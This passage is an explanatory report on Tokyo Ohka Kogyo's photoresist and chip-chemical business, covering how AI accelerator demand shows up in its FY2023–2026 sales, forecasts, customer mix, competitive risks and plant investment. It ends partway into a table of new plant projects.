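# Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and AI chip demand: sales, forecasts and plant investment since 2023

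## What TOK makes and where AI chips use it

Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) is a Japanese chemical company, based in Kawasaki, that makes materials consumed in semiconductor manufacturing. Its best-known product is photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid that factories coat on a wafer (the thin silicon disc that carries the chips) to print circuit patterns. The company began in 1936 as a laboratory making refined potassium hydroxide, and in 1968 it released the first Japanese-made photoresist for semiconductors. Until then, Japanese chip makers had imported all their photoresist, mostly from Kodak, but five Japanese companies now hold about 90% of the world market, according to the business journalist 田宮 (2025) in *世界シェア25％！ 東京応化工業が半導体｢EUVフォトレジスト｣で独走する理由*. TOK is the largest of the five, with 26.1% of the market, according to its annual integrated report, *統合レポート 2026* (2026).

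TOK's fiscal year (FY) is the calendar year. Its FY2025 sales were ¥237.0 billion, nearly all from two product groups. Electronic functional materials brought in ¥124.7 billion and high-purity chemicals ¥109.4 billion, according to Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *有価証券報告書* (2026), the securities report it filed in March 2026.

Electronic functional materials are mostly photoresists, but the category also includes materials for packaging chips and making displays. Chipmaking has front-end steps, which build circuits on the wafer, and back-end steps, which thin, stack, connect and package the finished chips. Front-end photoresists made up about 70% of the category's FY2025 sales, back-end materials 22%, and display and other materials 8%, according to Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *Business Results* (2026), a presentation of August 6, 2026. Those shares are roughly ¥87 billion, ¥27 billion and ¥10 billion.

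High-purity chemicals get less attention than photoresist, though they earn almost as much as the entire other group. They include developers, which dissolve part of the resist after exposure to leave the pattern; thinners, which are solvents that remove unwanted resist; and cleaning liquids and surface modifiers. Customers pay mostly for purity. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *Corporate Profile 2026* (2026) describes the contamination limit for chips with lines 10 nanometers wide as stricter than one drop of coffee in a 50-meter swimming pool.

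Photoresists take their names from the light that exposes them. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns:

| Resist | Wavelength of the light | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| EUV (extreme ultraviolet) | 13.5 nm | the finest layers of advanced chips, below 10 nm |
| ArF (argon fluoride laser) | 193 nm | 10 to 130 nm |
| KrF (krypton fluoride laser) | 248 nm | 130 to 250 nm |
| g/i-line (mercury lamp) | 365 nm for i-line | 250 to 350 nm, power chips, sensors |

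An advanced chip needs several of these resists because only some of its layers are fine enough to justify EUV. TOK sells all four types. In 2025 it ranked first by shipment volume in EUV, KrF and g/i-line resists and fourth in ArF, where its share was 14.4%.

### One AI accelerator, part by part

A data center AI accelerator contains several chips in one package. The processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), sits in the middle, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data quickly. A shared layer called the interposer connects the processor and memory, and sits on a package substrate. The industry calls this side-by-side arrangement 2.5D packaging. TOK's August 2026 presentation includes a diagram of such a package that matches the company's products to the parts.

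Production starts with the processor die (a die is a single chip before packaging). The factory drips resist onto a spinning wafer to form an even film, then shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit design. The light changes the resist chemically, and a developer washes away the unwanted part. The remaining resist protects the material beneath it while the factory etches away the uncovered material, and a cleaning step then removes the resist. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Field* describes this cycle, which the factory repeats layer by layer until the transistors and wiring are complete. TOK lists EUV, ArF, KrF and i-line resists for the GPU die, so a single processor can use nearly the full range. The cycle also uses TOK's developers and cleaning liquids.

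The memory goes through the same printing cycle at a different factory. An HBM stack has several DRAM dies, which store the data, on top of one logic die, which controls data transfer between the stack and the processor. TOK lists EUV, ArF and KrF resists for the DRAM dies, and the same three plus i-line resist for the logic die.

Chip makers once joined a chip to its frame with thin metal wires, but most advanced packages now use bumps, small metal terminals on the face of the chip. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *Semiconductor Packaging Manufacturing Field* describes how resist serves as a mold for these bumps. The factory coats the finished wafer with a thick layer of resist, opens holes in it by exposure and development, plates metal into the holes, and washes the resist away, leaving the metal standing. The smallest bumps, called micro-bumps, connect the layers of an HBM stack. TOK says it has a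 high share of the market for HBM materials but gives no figure.

A standard wafer is about three-quarters of a millimeter thick, which is too thick to stack, so the memory maker next grinds it down to a few hundredths of a millimeter. It then cuts out the dies, stacks them, and connects them through vertical metal channels called through-silicon vias (TSVs). The thinned wafer would bend and crack without support, so HBM makers temporarily glue it to a rigid carrier. Semiconductor Engineering's *Five Questions To Ask When Selecting A Temporary Bonding And Debonding System* lists HBM and AI accelerators among the devices that depend on this technique.

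TOK makes adhesives of this kind. It calls them WHS materials, after its "wafer handling system", and was already developing one for TSV production in 2010. In the August 2026 diagram, TOK lists WHS materials for the interposer and 2.5D packaging, but only resists and bump materials for the memory stack, so the diagram does not show that HBM makers use TOK's adhesives to build their stacks. TOK does aim to widen the use of WHS materials "across devices".

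The interposer is simpler than the chips it carries because its main job is wiring, but making it still requires lithography. TOK lists KrF resists for the interposer and special resists for the redistribution layers, the wiring that carries signals sideways from one chip's terminals to the next. The interposer also has to be thin, which is why making it requires the WHS materials.

In final assembly, the packaging plant mounts the processor and memory stacks on the interposer, attaches the assembly to the package substrate, and seals it. TOK has a smaller role at this stage. It lists WHS materials for 2.5D packaging and supplies high-purity chemicals to packaging plants, but lists no product for the package substrate.

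| Part or step | TOK materials in the August 2026 diagram | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| GPU die | EUV, ArF, KrF and i-line resists | print transistors and wiring |
| HBM logic die | EUV, ArF, KrF and i-line resists | print the stack's control circuits |
| HBM DRAM dies | EUV, ArF and KrF resists | print the memory circuits |
| Micro-bumps | bump-formation resists | act as molds for metal plating |
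| Interposer | KrF resists, redistribution-layer resists, WHS materials | print the wiring; hold the thin wafer |
| 2.5D packaging | WHS materials | hold the thin wafer during processing |

Few companies do this work. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes most of the leading AI processors and does much of the 2.5D packaging. SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the HBM, and Micron of the United States is the third supplier. Samsung also makes logic chips. Judging by who makes which part, the GPU resists and interposer materials should go largely to TSMC, and the DRAM and bump resists largely to the memory makers. TOK names only TSMC in the customer table of its securities report, where it accounted for 33.6% of FY2025 sales.

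### How WHS materials hold a thin wafer

The two WHS materials are an adhesive, applied at the start of a five-step sequence, and a cleaning thinner, which removes the adhesive at the end.

1. Temporary bonding. The factory coats the wafer with adhesive and presses it onto a stiff carrier.
2. Grinding. A machine grinds the exposed back of the wafer until only a thin layer of silicon is left. The carrier keeps it flat.
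3. Processing. With the wafer still on its carrier, the factory does the lithography and wet-chemical work on the newly exposed side.
4. Debonding. The factory separates the thin wafer from the carrier.
5. Cleaning. The thinner dissolves whatever adhesive remains.

The third and fourth steps are difficult because they place conflicting demands on the adhesive. It must withstand heat, solvents and vacuum without slipping, then release without cracking the silicon. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *Development of High Temperature Tolerant Temporary Adhesive* (2010) presents higher heat resistance as the main advance, because the plasma process that deposits insulating films on the wafer exposes the adhesive to harsh conditions. Each wafer that goes through the sequence uses up new adhesive and thinner.

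### Why sales follow wafers

The same holds for nearly everything TOK sells. A factory spins resist onto a wafer, uses it once and strips it off, whereas it can reuse the photomask on later wafers, a contrast Sean (2026), in *Photoresist vs Photomask*, draws for general readers. Resist is a consumable, and a rough formula gives the demand for it:

resist used ≈ wafers processed × coated layers per wafer × volume per coat

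sales ≈ resist used × price

Wafer output is only one of the factors that determine resist sales. The following example uses invented round numbers for one factory and one type of resist, which costs ¥100,000 per liter and takes 2 milliliters per coat.

| Invented case | Wafers per month | Coated layers | Resist used | Monthly sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older chip design | 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 liters | ¥100 million |
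| Newer design, same output | 10,000 | 60 | 1,200 liters | ¥120 million |
| Newer design, output down 10% | 9,000 | 60 | 1,080 liters | ¥108 million |

If output stays flat, ten more layers raise the supplier's sales by 20%. If output also falls by 10%, sales are still 8% higher than at the start. A higher resist price raises sales further. If the ten extra layers in the second case need a finer resist at ¥300,000 per liter, they cost ¥60 million instead of ¥20 million, and monthly sales reach ¥160 million. A move toward AI chips can therefore help TOK more than the number of wafers suggests, because the processors are complicated, and the bumps and the interposer add coating steps that a plain chip in a simple package does not have.

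Resist use per wafer can also fall. One EUV exposure can replace two or more ArF exposures, which reduces the number of coats, though each coat costs more. Factories also try to use less resist per coat.

TOK's results loosely fit the formula. Its sales rose 17.9% in FY2025, while the area of silicon wafers shipped worldwide grew 5.8%, according to a comparison TOK makes using data from the industry association SEMI. More layers and more expensive resists would produce such a gap, but so would a larger market share or a weaker yen, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

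Companies that make chip-factory equipment, by contrast, earn most of their money when a customer builds or refits a plant. An EUV exposure machine costs about ¥15 billion, the next generation about ¥45 billion, and a complete plant for 2-nanometer chips around ¥2 trillion, according to Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *Message From CEO*. The world market for semiconductor photoresist was $3.08 billion in 2025, or about ¥460 billion at that year's average exchange rate, so one such plant costs more than four times what the world spent on resist that year.

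An equipment maker's sales can therefore collapse when chip companies stop expanding, even if every existing plant is running at full capacity. TOK would still sell resist to those plants, but if they cut production, they would need less of it almost at once. TOK manufactures to expected demand and reports no orders, so there are no order figures to show a drop in advance. It names customers' new factories as a source of growth in high-purity chemicals, but those sales come once the factories are processing wafers.

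## Sales, profits and forecasts from 2023 to 2026

TOK's sales fell 7.5% in 2023, to ¥162.3 billion, as many chip makers cut production. Phone and PC sales had weakened after the pandemic, electronics companies were using up chips they had stockpiled, and memory makers ran their plants well below capacity. TOK cut its forecast for the year in July. The AI boom had already started, as OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Nvidia's sales of AI processors rose sharply during 2023, but those processors used only a small part of the world's wafers.

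Profit fell much further than sales in FY2023. Ordinary income fell 22%, according to the five-year record in Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's (TOK's) securities report. This Japanese measure starts with operating income (profit from the business itself, before interest, one-off items and tax) and adds interest, dividends, subsidies and currency gains or losses. Net profit fell 35%. This is what remains for TOK's shareholders after tax and outside investors' share of subsidiary profits.

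| Billions of yen | Sales | Change in sales | Operating income | Ordinary income | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2022 | 175.4 | +25.3% | – | 31.0 | 19.7 |
| FY2023 | 162.3 | −7.5% | 22.7 | 24.3 | 12.7 |
| FY2024 | 201.0 | +23.8% | 33.1 | 34.6 | 22.7 |
| FY2025 | 237.0 | +17.9% | 47.4 | 49.3 | 33.3 |
| FY2026, forecast of July 30, 2026 | 291.0 | +22.8% | 60.6 | 63.0 | 42.6 |

Sales recovered quickly, and in FY2024 they were 15% above their FY2022 level. They have risen every half-year since the first half of 2024, from ¥94.7 billion to ¥106.2 billion, ¥111.6 billion, ¥125.4 billion, and then ¥139.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

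Profit swings more than sales because staff, buildings and research cost about the same whether a plant is busy or not. This helped TOK in FY2025, when gross profit (sales minus the cost of making the goods) rose by ¥16.0 billion, while selling, research and administrative costs rose by only ¥1.7 billion. Operating income therefore rose by ¥14.3 billion, or 43%.

Part of that growth will not recur. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *Consolidated Financial Results for the Fiscal Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) attributes the growth to higher sales of expensive products and a one-off profit from recognizing development-related materials as inventory. Recording the materials this way raises profit without any sale to a customer. TOK later put the gain at ¥2.0 billion. Without it, operating income would have grown 37%, still twice as fast as sales. A further payment of ¥1.4 billion for the equipment business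 that TOK had sold separately raised net profit.

### Forecasts and revisions

Since the 2023 cut, TOK's forecasts have mostly been too low. On February 13, 2024, it predicted sales of ¥83.1 billion and operating income of ¥11.1 billion for the first half of that year. Actual sales were 14% higher, at ¥94.7 billion. TOK raised its forecasts for the half and the full year on July 26 in its *Notice on Revisions of Forecasts* (2024).

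The pattern was clearer in FY2025. In August 2025, TOK forecast full-year sales of ¥227.0 billion and operating income of ¥40.0 billion. It kept that forecast in November, when it reported nine-month sales of ¥172.7 billion and operating income of ¥31.8 billion. That left about ¥54 billion of sales and ¥8 billion of operating income for the fourth quarter, a sharp drop from about ¥61 billion and ¥12 billion in the third. Actual fourth-quarter sales were about ¥64 billion, and operating income was about ¥15.5 billion.

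TOK raised its 2025 forecast on January 30, 2026, a month after the year ended. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *Notice on Revisions of Forecasts* (2026) attributes the increase to demand for generative AI and to exchange rates. The currency effect is plausible. TOK had assumed ¥140 per dollar for the second half of 2025, according to Quartr's *Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (4186) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025). The actual average was about ¥150, judging by TOK's averages for the first half and the full year. The inventory gain probably helped too, which would partly explain why the operating income forecast rose 18% and the sales forecast only 4%.

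| Forecast date | For | Sales (¥ billion) | Operating income (¥ billion) | TOK's stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 6, 2025 | FY2025 | 227.0 | 40.0 | |
| January 30, 2026 | FY2025 | 237.0 | 47.3 | generative AI demand, exchange rates |
| February 9, 2026 | FY2026 | 261.0 | 52.2 | data center AI, materials for advanced chips, customers' new plants |
| July 30, 2026 | FY2026 | 291.0 | 60.6 | AI servers for data centers, exchange rates |

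TOK's first forecast for FY2026 was also cautious. The company expected first-half sales of ¥125.0 billion, slightly below sales in the second half of 2025, and first-half operating income of ¥24.3 billion, down from ¥27.5 billion. TOK did not change the forecast on May 11, when it published its *Consolidated Financial Results for the First Quarter* (2026).

TOK then raised its full-year sales forecast by ¥30.0 billion on July 30 (*Notice on Revisions of Forecasts*, 2026). About half of the increase came from first-half sales, which had already beaten the February forecast by ¥14.7 billion. The other ¥15.3 billion came from raising the second-half forecast from ¥136.0 billion to ¥151.3 billion. Of the ¥8.4 billion increase in forecast operating income, ¥4.5 billion came from the first half and ¥3.9 billion from the second.

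The yen was again weaker than TOK assumed, averaging ¥157.4 per dollar in the first half against ¥150 in the February forecast. Even if TOK had made every sale in dollars, this would have added only about 5% to first-half sales in yen. Sales were 11.7% above forecast, so most of the excess must have come from larger volumes or a larger share of higher-priced products. TOK now assumes ¥155 for the second half.

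A second increase followed on November 10, with the third-quarter results, according to the business magazine FACTA's *シェアトップ／快進撃続く「東京応化工業」揺さぶるJSRの「MOR」* (2026). The FY2026 forecasts in this section all date from July 30, before that increase.

This record suggests that TOK's forecasts are cautious, at least while demand is growing. They are less reliable in a downturn. TOK has no order book on which to base them, and in 2023 it had to cut its forecast halfway through the year.

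### What raised operating income in 2026

In the first half of 2026, sales rose 25.1% from a year earlier and operating income rose 45.4%, from ¥19.8 billion to ¥28.8 billion (TOK rounds down). Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's August presentation divides the increase into three parts and does the same for the full-year forecast. Subtracting one from the other gives the breakdown TOK expects for the second half:

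| Billions of yen | First half, actual | Second half, implied | Full year, July forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income in 2025 | 19.8 | 25.5 | 45.3 |
| Sales volume, product mix and similar | +15.3 | +14.7 | +30.0 |
| Currency and price changes | +1.0 | +1.6 | +2.6 |
| Higher expenses | −7.3 | −10.0 | −17.3 |
| Operating income in 2026 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 60.6 |

The full-year column uses ¥45.3 billion as the 2025 base because TOK excludes the ¥2.0 billion inventory gain. From that base, TOK expects operating income to grow by 34% in FY2026, compared with 28% from the reported ¥47.4 billion. The 34% figure is a better guide to the underlying business. TOK does not adjust the first-half figure, so the gain presumably fell in the second half of 2025.

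Higher volume and a shift in mix toward products that earn more per liter account for nearly all the improvement. TOK does not separate the two, so the breakdown does not show how much of the ¥15.3 billion came from each.

The yen weakened from an average of ¥147.0 per dollar in the first half of 2025 to ¥157.4 a year later, which made the same dollar sales worth 7% more in yen. Yet TOK puts the combined effect of currency and price changes on profit at just ¥1.0 billion, which looks surprisingly small. One possible explanation is that TOK lowered some prices, which would offset part of the currency gain in the combined figure. The weaker yen also raised the yen cost of foreign wages and imported raw materials, and TOK may have counted some of that increase under expenses.

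The weaker yen could have had a larger effect on sales. If all of TOK's sales had been in dollars, the weaker yen would have contributed about 7 percentage points of the 25.1% growth, and sales at a constant exchange rate would have grown about 17%. This is a rough upper limit on the currency effect, because TOK also sells in yen and other currencies, but even at that limit the exchange rate would not explain most of the growth.

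Rising expenses were already slowing TOK's profit in the spring. Operating income fell from ¥15.0 billion in the first quarter to ¥13.7 billion in the second, because a ¥4.1 billion increase in expenses outweighed gains of ¥1.8 billion from sales and product mix and ¥1.0 billion from currency and prices. Over the first half, research spending rose by ¥1.5 billion and depreciation, the yearly charge for the wear of plants and equipment, rose by ¥1.3 billion. TOK also mentions raw materials and other fixed costs, and it has raised base salaries by more than 5% a year for five consecutive years.

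TOK expects this to continue in the second half. In the first half, about ¥32 of every extra ¥100 of sales, compared with a year earlier, reached operating income. The July forecast implies about ¥24 for the second half, after removing the inventory gain from the 2025 figure. One quarter's dip is weak evidence of a trend, and TOK's forecasts tend to be pessimistic, but sales would have to keep growing quickly to cover costs that are rising at this rate.

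The 2023 slump came after customers had bought more chips than they needed. TOK's own accounts give little sign that goods are piling up again. Its inventories grew by about 10% between December 2025 and June 2026, to ¥48.3 billion, while first-half sales were 11% higher than in the previous half. Money owed by customers grew somewhat faster, by 15%, to ¥56.1 billion. Cash from operations rose to ¥21.6 billion, from ¥15.8 billion a year earlier, so the extra profit was accompanied by extra cash. Chip makers or the companies that buy their chips could still be holding stockpiles, which would not appear on TOK's balance sheet.

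First-half net profit rose 49.9%, to ¥20.4 billion. One-off items had little effect on the comparison, because TOK gained ¥0.9 billion from selling shares in other companies in 2026 and the ¥1.4 billion payment for its former equipment business came in the first half of 2025.

### The targets for 2027

TOK's Medium-Term Plan 2027 covers 2025 to 2027 and sets targets for the final year. The original targets were ¥270 billion in sales and ¥48 billion in operating income. On February 9, 2026, the board raised them to ¥295 billion and ¥58 billion. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (2026) cited changes in the business environment and a yen that had stayed weaker than the company assumed.

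TOK's old profit target of ¥48.0 billion for FY2027 had become too easy. The company earned ¥47.4 billion in FY2025, the plan's first year, and its forecast for FY2026, published the same day as the new targets, was above ¥48.0 billion.

Less than six months after TOK set its new profit targets, its forecast exceeded them. EBITDA, the third measure in this table, is operating income plus depreciation and amortization. It roughly measures the cash the business generates before paying for new plants.

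| Billions of yen | FY2025 result | FY2026 forecast, July 30, 2026 | FY2027 target | Forecast against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 237.0 | 291.0 | 295.0 | −4.0 |
| Operating income | 47.4 | 60.6 | 58.0 | +2.6 |
| EBITDA | 56.2 | 72.2 | 72.0 | +0.2 |

Under the July forecast, TOK would reach both of its 2027 profit targets a year early, in FY2026, while sales would fall just short of the 2027 target. The forecast implies an operating margin (operating income as a share of sales) of 20.8%, compared with 19.7% under the 2027 targets and about 14% in FY2023.

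The sales gap was small, so the November increase may have closed it. Second-half sales would need to be only 2.6% above the July forecast, and TOK beat its first-half forecast by more than 10%. FACTA describes the company as on course to achieve the plan a year early. That could include sales, although TOK used similar words in August about the two profit measures alone.

A stronger yen could undo part of this. At ¥150 per dollar instead of ¥155, second-half sales would be up to ¥4.9 billion lower, again assuming all sales are in dollars. The July forecast puts operating income somewhat above its target but EBITDA only just above its target of ¥72.0 billion, so even a modest currency move could push EBITDA back below that level.

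## How much of the growth comes from AI, and from which customers

TOK does not publish the share of its sales that comes from AI. It reports as a single business and breaks down sales only by product group, by region and for one customer, TSMC, so any figure for AI has to be inferred from those breakdowns.

Tokyo Ohka Kogyo has gradually come to attribute its growth to AI alone, though it has never said how much growth came from any of the causes it names. In its March 2025 securities report, it attributed 2024's growth to advanced chips for generative AI and to products for China. A year later, it described 2025 as a year of strong AI demand, steady replacement of old PCs and weak smartphone demand. In its August 2026 presentation, it attributed the first half's growth to AI servers for data centers and mentioned no other market.

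### TSMC

The best evidence is in the customer table, which shows that TSMC's purchases from TOK have risen 75% in two years, while purchases by all other customers have risen 35%.

| Billions of yen | FY2023 | FY2024 | FY2025 | Change in FY2024 | Change in FY2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 45.4 | 61.1 | 79.6 | +35% | +30% |
| All other customers | 116.9 | 139.8 | 157.4 | +20% | +13% |
| Total | 162.3 | 201.0 | 237.0 | +24% | +18% |
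| TSMC's share of sales | 28.0% | 30.4% | 33.6% | | |

TOK's sales grew by ¥36.1 billion in FY2025, and TSMC accounted for ¥18.5 billion, or 51%, of that growth, up from 41% in FY2024. If TSMC's purchases had grown only as fast as other customers' in FY2025, TOK's total sales would have risen by about 13% instead of 18%.

TSMC's purchases from TOK don't measure AI demand alone. According to TSMC's *2024 Annual Report*, most of its revenue comes from customers in high-performance computing, smartphones, connected devices, cars and consumer electronics. High-performance computing includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers as well as AI chips. TSMC's purchases could also have risen because TOK won orders from a rival, or because a new generation of phone chips needed more layers of expensive resist.

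AI's contribution could also be higher than 51%, because the memory beside an AI processor comes from other companies, whose purchases are in the "all other customers" row.

Still, AI is the most likely reason for most of TSMC's increase in FY2025. TOK described smartphone demand as weak that year, and phones are the other large market for TSMC's most advanced chips. TOK publishes the customer table only in its annual securities report, so the figure for 2026 should appear in March 2027.

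### Samsung and SK hynix

Japanese disclosure rules require a company to name any customer that accounts for at least 10% of its sales. For TOK, that threshold was ¥23.7 billion in FY2025. TOK names only TSMC, so Samsung and SK hynix each bought less than that, unless they bought through several subsidiaries or trading companies that TOK counts separately.

That limit is loose because two customers just under the threshold would together have bought ¥47 billion, more than TOK's total sales in South Korea (¥30.4 billion).

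| Billions of yen | FY2024 | FY2025 | Change | Share of TOK's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 68.6 | 85.6 | +25% | 47% |
| China | 42.8 | 48.6 | +14% | 16% |
| Japan | 32.5 | 36.6 | +13% | 11% |
| South Korea | 26.3 | 30.4 | +16% | 11% |
| United States | 19.6 | 24.0 | +23% | 12% |
| Other | 11.2 | 11.7 | +5% | 2% |

TOK's sales in South Korea grew slightly more slowly than its total sales in FY2025, which suggests that the memory makers Samsung and SK hynix were not a main source of growth that year. The regional figure is an imperfect measure of sales to them, though, because it includes other Korean customers, such as display makers, and excludes whatever the two companies bought for their plants in China and Samsung bought for its plant in Texas.

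TOK's Korean subsidiary, TOK Advanced Materials, had sales of ¥33.1 billion in FY2025. That is ¥2.7 billion more than TOK's sales in Korea, so the subsidiary must also sell abroad or to other TOK companies. TOK owns 90% of the subsidiary and set it up in 2012 under a joint-venture agreement to develop, make and sell photoresist with Samsung C&T, a trading and construction company in the same group as Samsung Electronics. The partnership suggests that Samsung's chip business is an important customer, but it does not show how much Samsung buys or whether SK hynix is also an important customer.

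The Taiwanese figure is easier to interpret because TOK's sales in Taiwan were only ¥6.0 billion higher than its sales to TSMC, which also has plants in Japan, China and the United States. In FY2025, sales to TSMC rose by ¥18.5 billion while sales in Taiwan rose by ¥17.0 billion, so either TSMC bought more for its plants abroad or TOK's other Taiwanese customers bought less.

China accounted for about a sixth of the growth, and probably little of that came from AI. Export controls keep EUV machines out of the country, so its factories mostly make older kinds of chips, although some produce AI processors with ArF equipment.

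TOK does not disclose how much of its sales growth comes from AI, but these figures allow a rough estimate for FY2025 using assumed percentages. If AI accounted for 40% of the extra sales to TSMC and 10% of the extra sales to all other customers, it would have produced about a quarter of TOK's growth. If those shares were 80% and 40%, it would have produced about 60%. For AI to explain nearly all of the growth, the shares would have to be well above 80% and 40%.

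### Growth by product

The more recent product figures, from TOK's August 2026 presentation, are growth rates for each type of electronic functional material, apparently rounded to the nearest 5%. The second-half column below is calculated from TOK's first-half results and its full-year forecast of July 30, before the November increase.

| Growth from a year earlier | First half of 2026, actual | Second half, implied | Full year, July forecast |
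|---|---|---|---|
| EUV and ArF resists | +35% | about +15% | +25% |
| KrF resists | +30% | about +10% | +20% |
| g/i-line resists | +15% | about +5% | +10% |
| All front-end photoresists | +30% | about +10% | +20% |
| Back-end materials | +25% | about +60% | +45% |
| Display and other | +15% | about +5% | +10% |

For the last three rows, TOK also gives each category's share of sales, which can be converted to yen. Back-end materials, for example, made up 22% of the group's ¥74.2 billion in first-half sales, or about ¥16.3 billion. TOK forecasts that they will make up 25% of the full year's ¥155.0 billion, or ¥38.8 billion, which leaves ¥22.4 billion for the second half. The same calculation gives ¥14.1 billion for the second half of 2025. The 60% increase is approximate because the published numbers are rounded, and they would fit anything from about 55% to 70%. TOK gives no shares for the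 three types of front-end resist, so their second-half figures are based on the assumption that each type's 2025 sales were split between the two halves in the same proportion as front-end resist sales overall.

The first-half growth is consistent with AI demand but does not prove that AI caused it. EUV and ArF resists grew fastest, but chip makers use them for phone processors as well as AI chips. KrF resists grew almost as fast, and they are used to make ordinary memory chips as well as HBM and interposers. Even g/i-line resists, whose main uses include power chips and sensors, grew by 15%, which suggests a recovery beyond AI.

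Back-end materials grew more slowly than front-end resists, which was surprising because they include TOK's products for 2.5D packaging. The forecast reverses this in the second half. Sales of front-end resists would stay at about ¥53 billion, while sales of back-end materials would rise by more than a third from the first half. Back-end materials would account for more than half of the group's year-on-year growth, up from less than a fifth in the first half.

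TOK's habit of forecasting cautiously may explain some of that contrast, because flat resist sales would be a sharp change after two years of growth. The jump it forecasts in back-end sales is harder to explain this way, because a cautious company would be unlikely to predict one unless customers had told it to expect it. TOK also describes its sales for 2.5D packaging and HBM as growing strongly.

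TOK's boldest forecast is for WHS materials, the adhesives and thinners used to handle thin wafers. It expects their sales to rise by 700% between 2024 and 2027, to eight times the 2024 level, which is equivalent to doubling every year. TOK does not disclose its 2024 sales of these materials, so the effect on the company is hard to judge. For example, sales of ¥0.5 billion in 2024 would grow to ¥4 billion, while sales of ¥2 billion would grow to ¥16 billion.

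TOK expects its back-end sales to grow by about ¥11 billion in 2026. A doubling of WHS sales this year could account for all of that growth only if those sales had already reached ¥11 billion in 2025, or about 40% of the back-end total. If they were lower, sales of bump resists and other packaging materials must be growing quickly too.

Growth in AI server volumes alone would not produce an eightfold rise in WHS sales. In a forecast in TOK's presentation, based on data from the market researcher Fuji Chimera Research Institute, yearly volumes rise from 2.0 million in 2024 to 4.2 million in 2027, so WHS sales per server would also have to almost quadruple. Larger interposers or a bigger market share could contribute, as could uses outside AI servers, which TOK is pursuing. In the same forecast, server growth slows from 29% in 2027 to 6% in 2030.

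None of this covers high-purity chemicals, which make up 46% of TOK's sales and which TOK doesn't break down by product in its published figures. Their sales grew 27% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, faster than sales of electronic functional materials in both years. In the first half of 2026 they grew 21%, while sales of electronic functional materials grew 27.5%. Some of the growth in high-purity chemicals comes from customers' new factories, which use them whether or not they make AI chips.

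### Other suppliers are growing too

Shin-Etsu Chemical, which makes silicon wafers and competes with TOK in photoresist, also increased its operating profit from semiconductor materials by 28% in April to September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *AI需求推升信越化學獲利 半導體材料營益增28%* (2026). The article attributes the increase to data center construction and AI investment, which raised demand for both wafers and resist.

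Packaging suppliers did even better. Sumitomo Bakelite's operating profit rose 58% on 23% higher revenue in the same six months, and AI servers drove sales of its packaging materials (Chiang, 2026, *Sumitomo Bakelite raises 2026 profit forecast on AI packaging boom*). Resonac, which also makes packaging materials, increased its core operating profit by 136% in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Japan’s Resonac Sees Core Profit Rise 136% as Chip Materials Demand Grows* (2026) attributes the rise to a recovery in memory as well as chip materials.

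So the rise is industry-wide, and TOK did not need to take business from competitors to grow. It is unclear whether it did. TOK's operating income rose 45% in January to June, faster than Shin-Etsu's semiconductor profit, but the two figures cover different periods, and Shin-Etsu's includes wafers, a separate market with its own prices.

### What could reverse the growth

TOK's sales have fallen twice since 2018, both times during a chip industry downturn. In 2019 sales fell 2.3% to ¥102.8 billion and net profit fell 21%, according to the five-year record the company published in March 2023. Sales fell more sharply in 2023, and operating income dropped by a quarter, according to the company's *2023年12月期 決算短信〔日本基準〕（連結）* (2024).

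AI demand was too small to cushion the 2023 slump, but it has grown enough that a drop could now cause one. Investors are already nervous. When the equipment maker Tokyo Electron forecast nearly 90% growth in annual operating profit, Chiang (2026), in *TEL sees 90% profit surge as AI chip demand stays strong*, noted mounting concern about an AI bubble. A pause in new data centers would reduce orders from TSMC and the memory makers at the same time, so having several customers would protect TOK less than usual.

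Reliance on TSMC makes this worse. If TSMC cut its purchases by 20% from their 2025 level, TOK's sales would fall by ¥15.9 billion, or 6.7%, almost as much as they fell in all of 2023. A buyer of that size can also press for lower prices. TOK's latest securities report lists 13 kinds of risk, but not dependence on one customer. TOK has some protection because chip makers must test a new resist at length before using it in production, so they don't change suppliers lightly.

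TOK is increasingly worried about its supply of raw materials. Its securities report for 2024 mentioned accidents at suppliers as a possible cause of shortages, and the 2025 report added geopolitical risk. TOK buys from several suppliers where it can and is linking its demand forecasts, purchasing, inventory and production through digital systems. It also seems to be holding larger inventories. The parent company's raw materials and supplies grew by 31% during 2025, to ¥15.2 billion, although the accounting change that produced that year's one-off inventory gain may explain part of the increase.

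The main technical threat is metal-oxide EUV resist. Conventional EUV resists are carbon-based polymers, while metal-oxide resists contain clusters of a metal, usually tin, which absorb more EUV light and withstand etching better. A factory can therefore use a thinner film, which suits very fine patterns because tall, narrow lines of resist tend to collapse. JSR, a Japanese rival, bought the American metal-oxide specialist Inpria in 2021.

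FACTA describes TOK and JSR as the two leaders in EUV resist and JSR's metal-oxide product as a threat to TOK's position. It says the choice of Mitsui Chemicals as JSR's buyer is a relief for TOK, but that risks remain. If chip makers adopted metal-oxide resist for the finest layers, TOK would lose sales in its fastest-growing group of resists. TOK does not report EUV and ArF sales separately, so the size of the potential loss is unknown. Its KrF and g/i-line resists would be largely unaffected, since chip makers would still use them for coarser layers.

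TOK's public response is vague. In August 2026 it promised "various next-generation EUV photoresists" and a broader range of technologies, without mentioning metal oxides. It did raise its 2026 research budget in July, from ¥18.2 billion to ¥19.2 billion, which is 23% more than it spent in 2025. It does not disclose how much of that goes to EUV.

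## New plants in Japan and South Korea, and what they cost

As of August 6, 2026, TOK planned capital spending of ¥35.6 billion for the year, up from ¥28.7 billion in FY2025 and almost twice its research budget. Its four largest recent projects, two in Japan and two in South Korea, together cost about ¥52 billion over several years.

| Project | Purpose | Cost | Start | Status | Chip factories nearby |
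|---|---|---|---|---|---|
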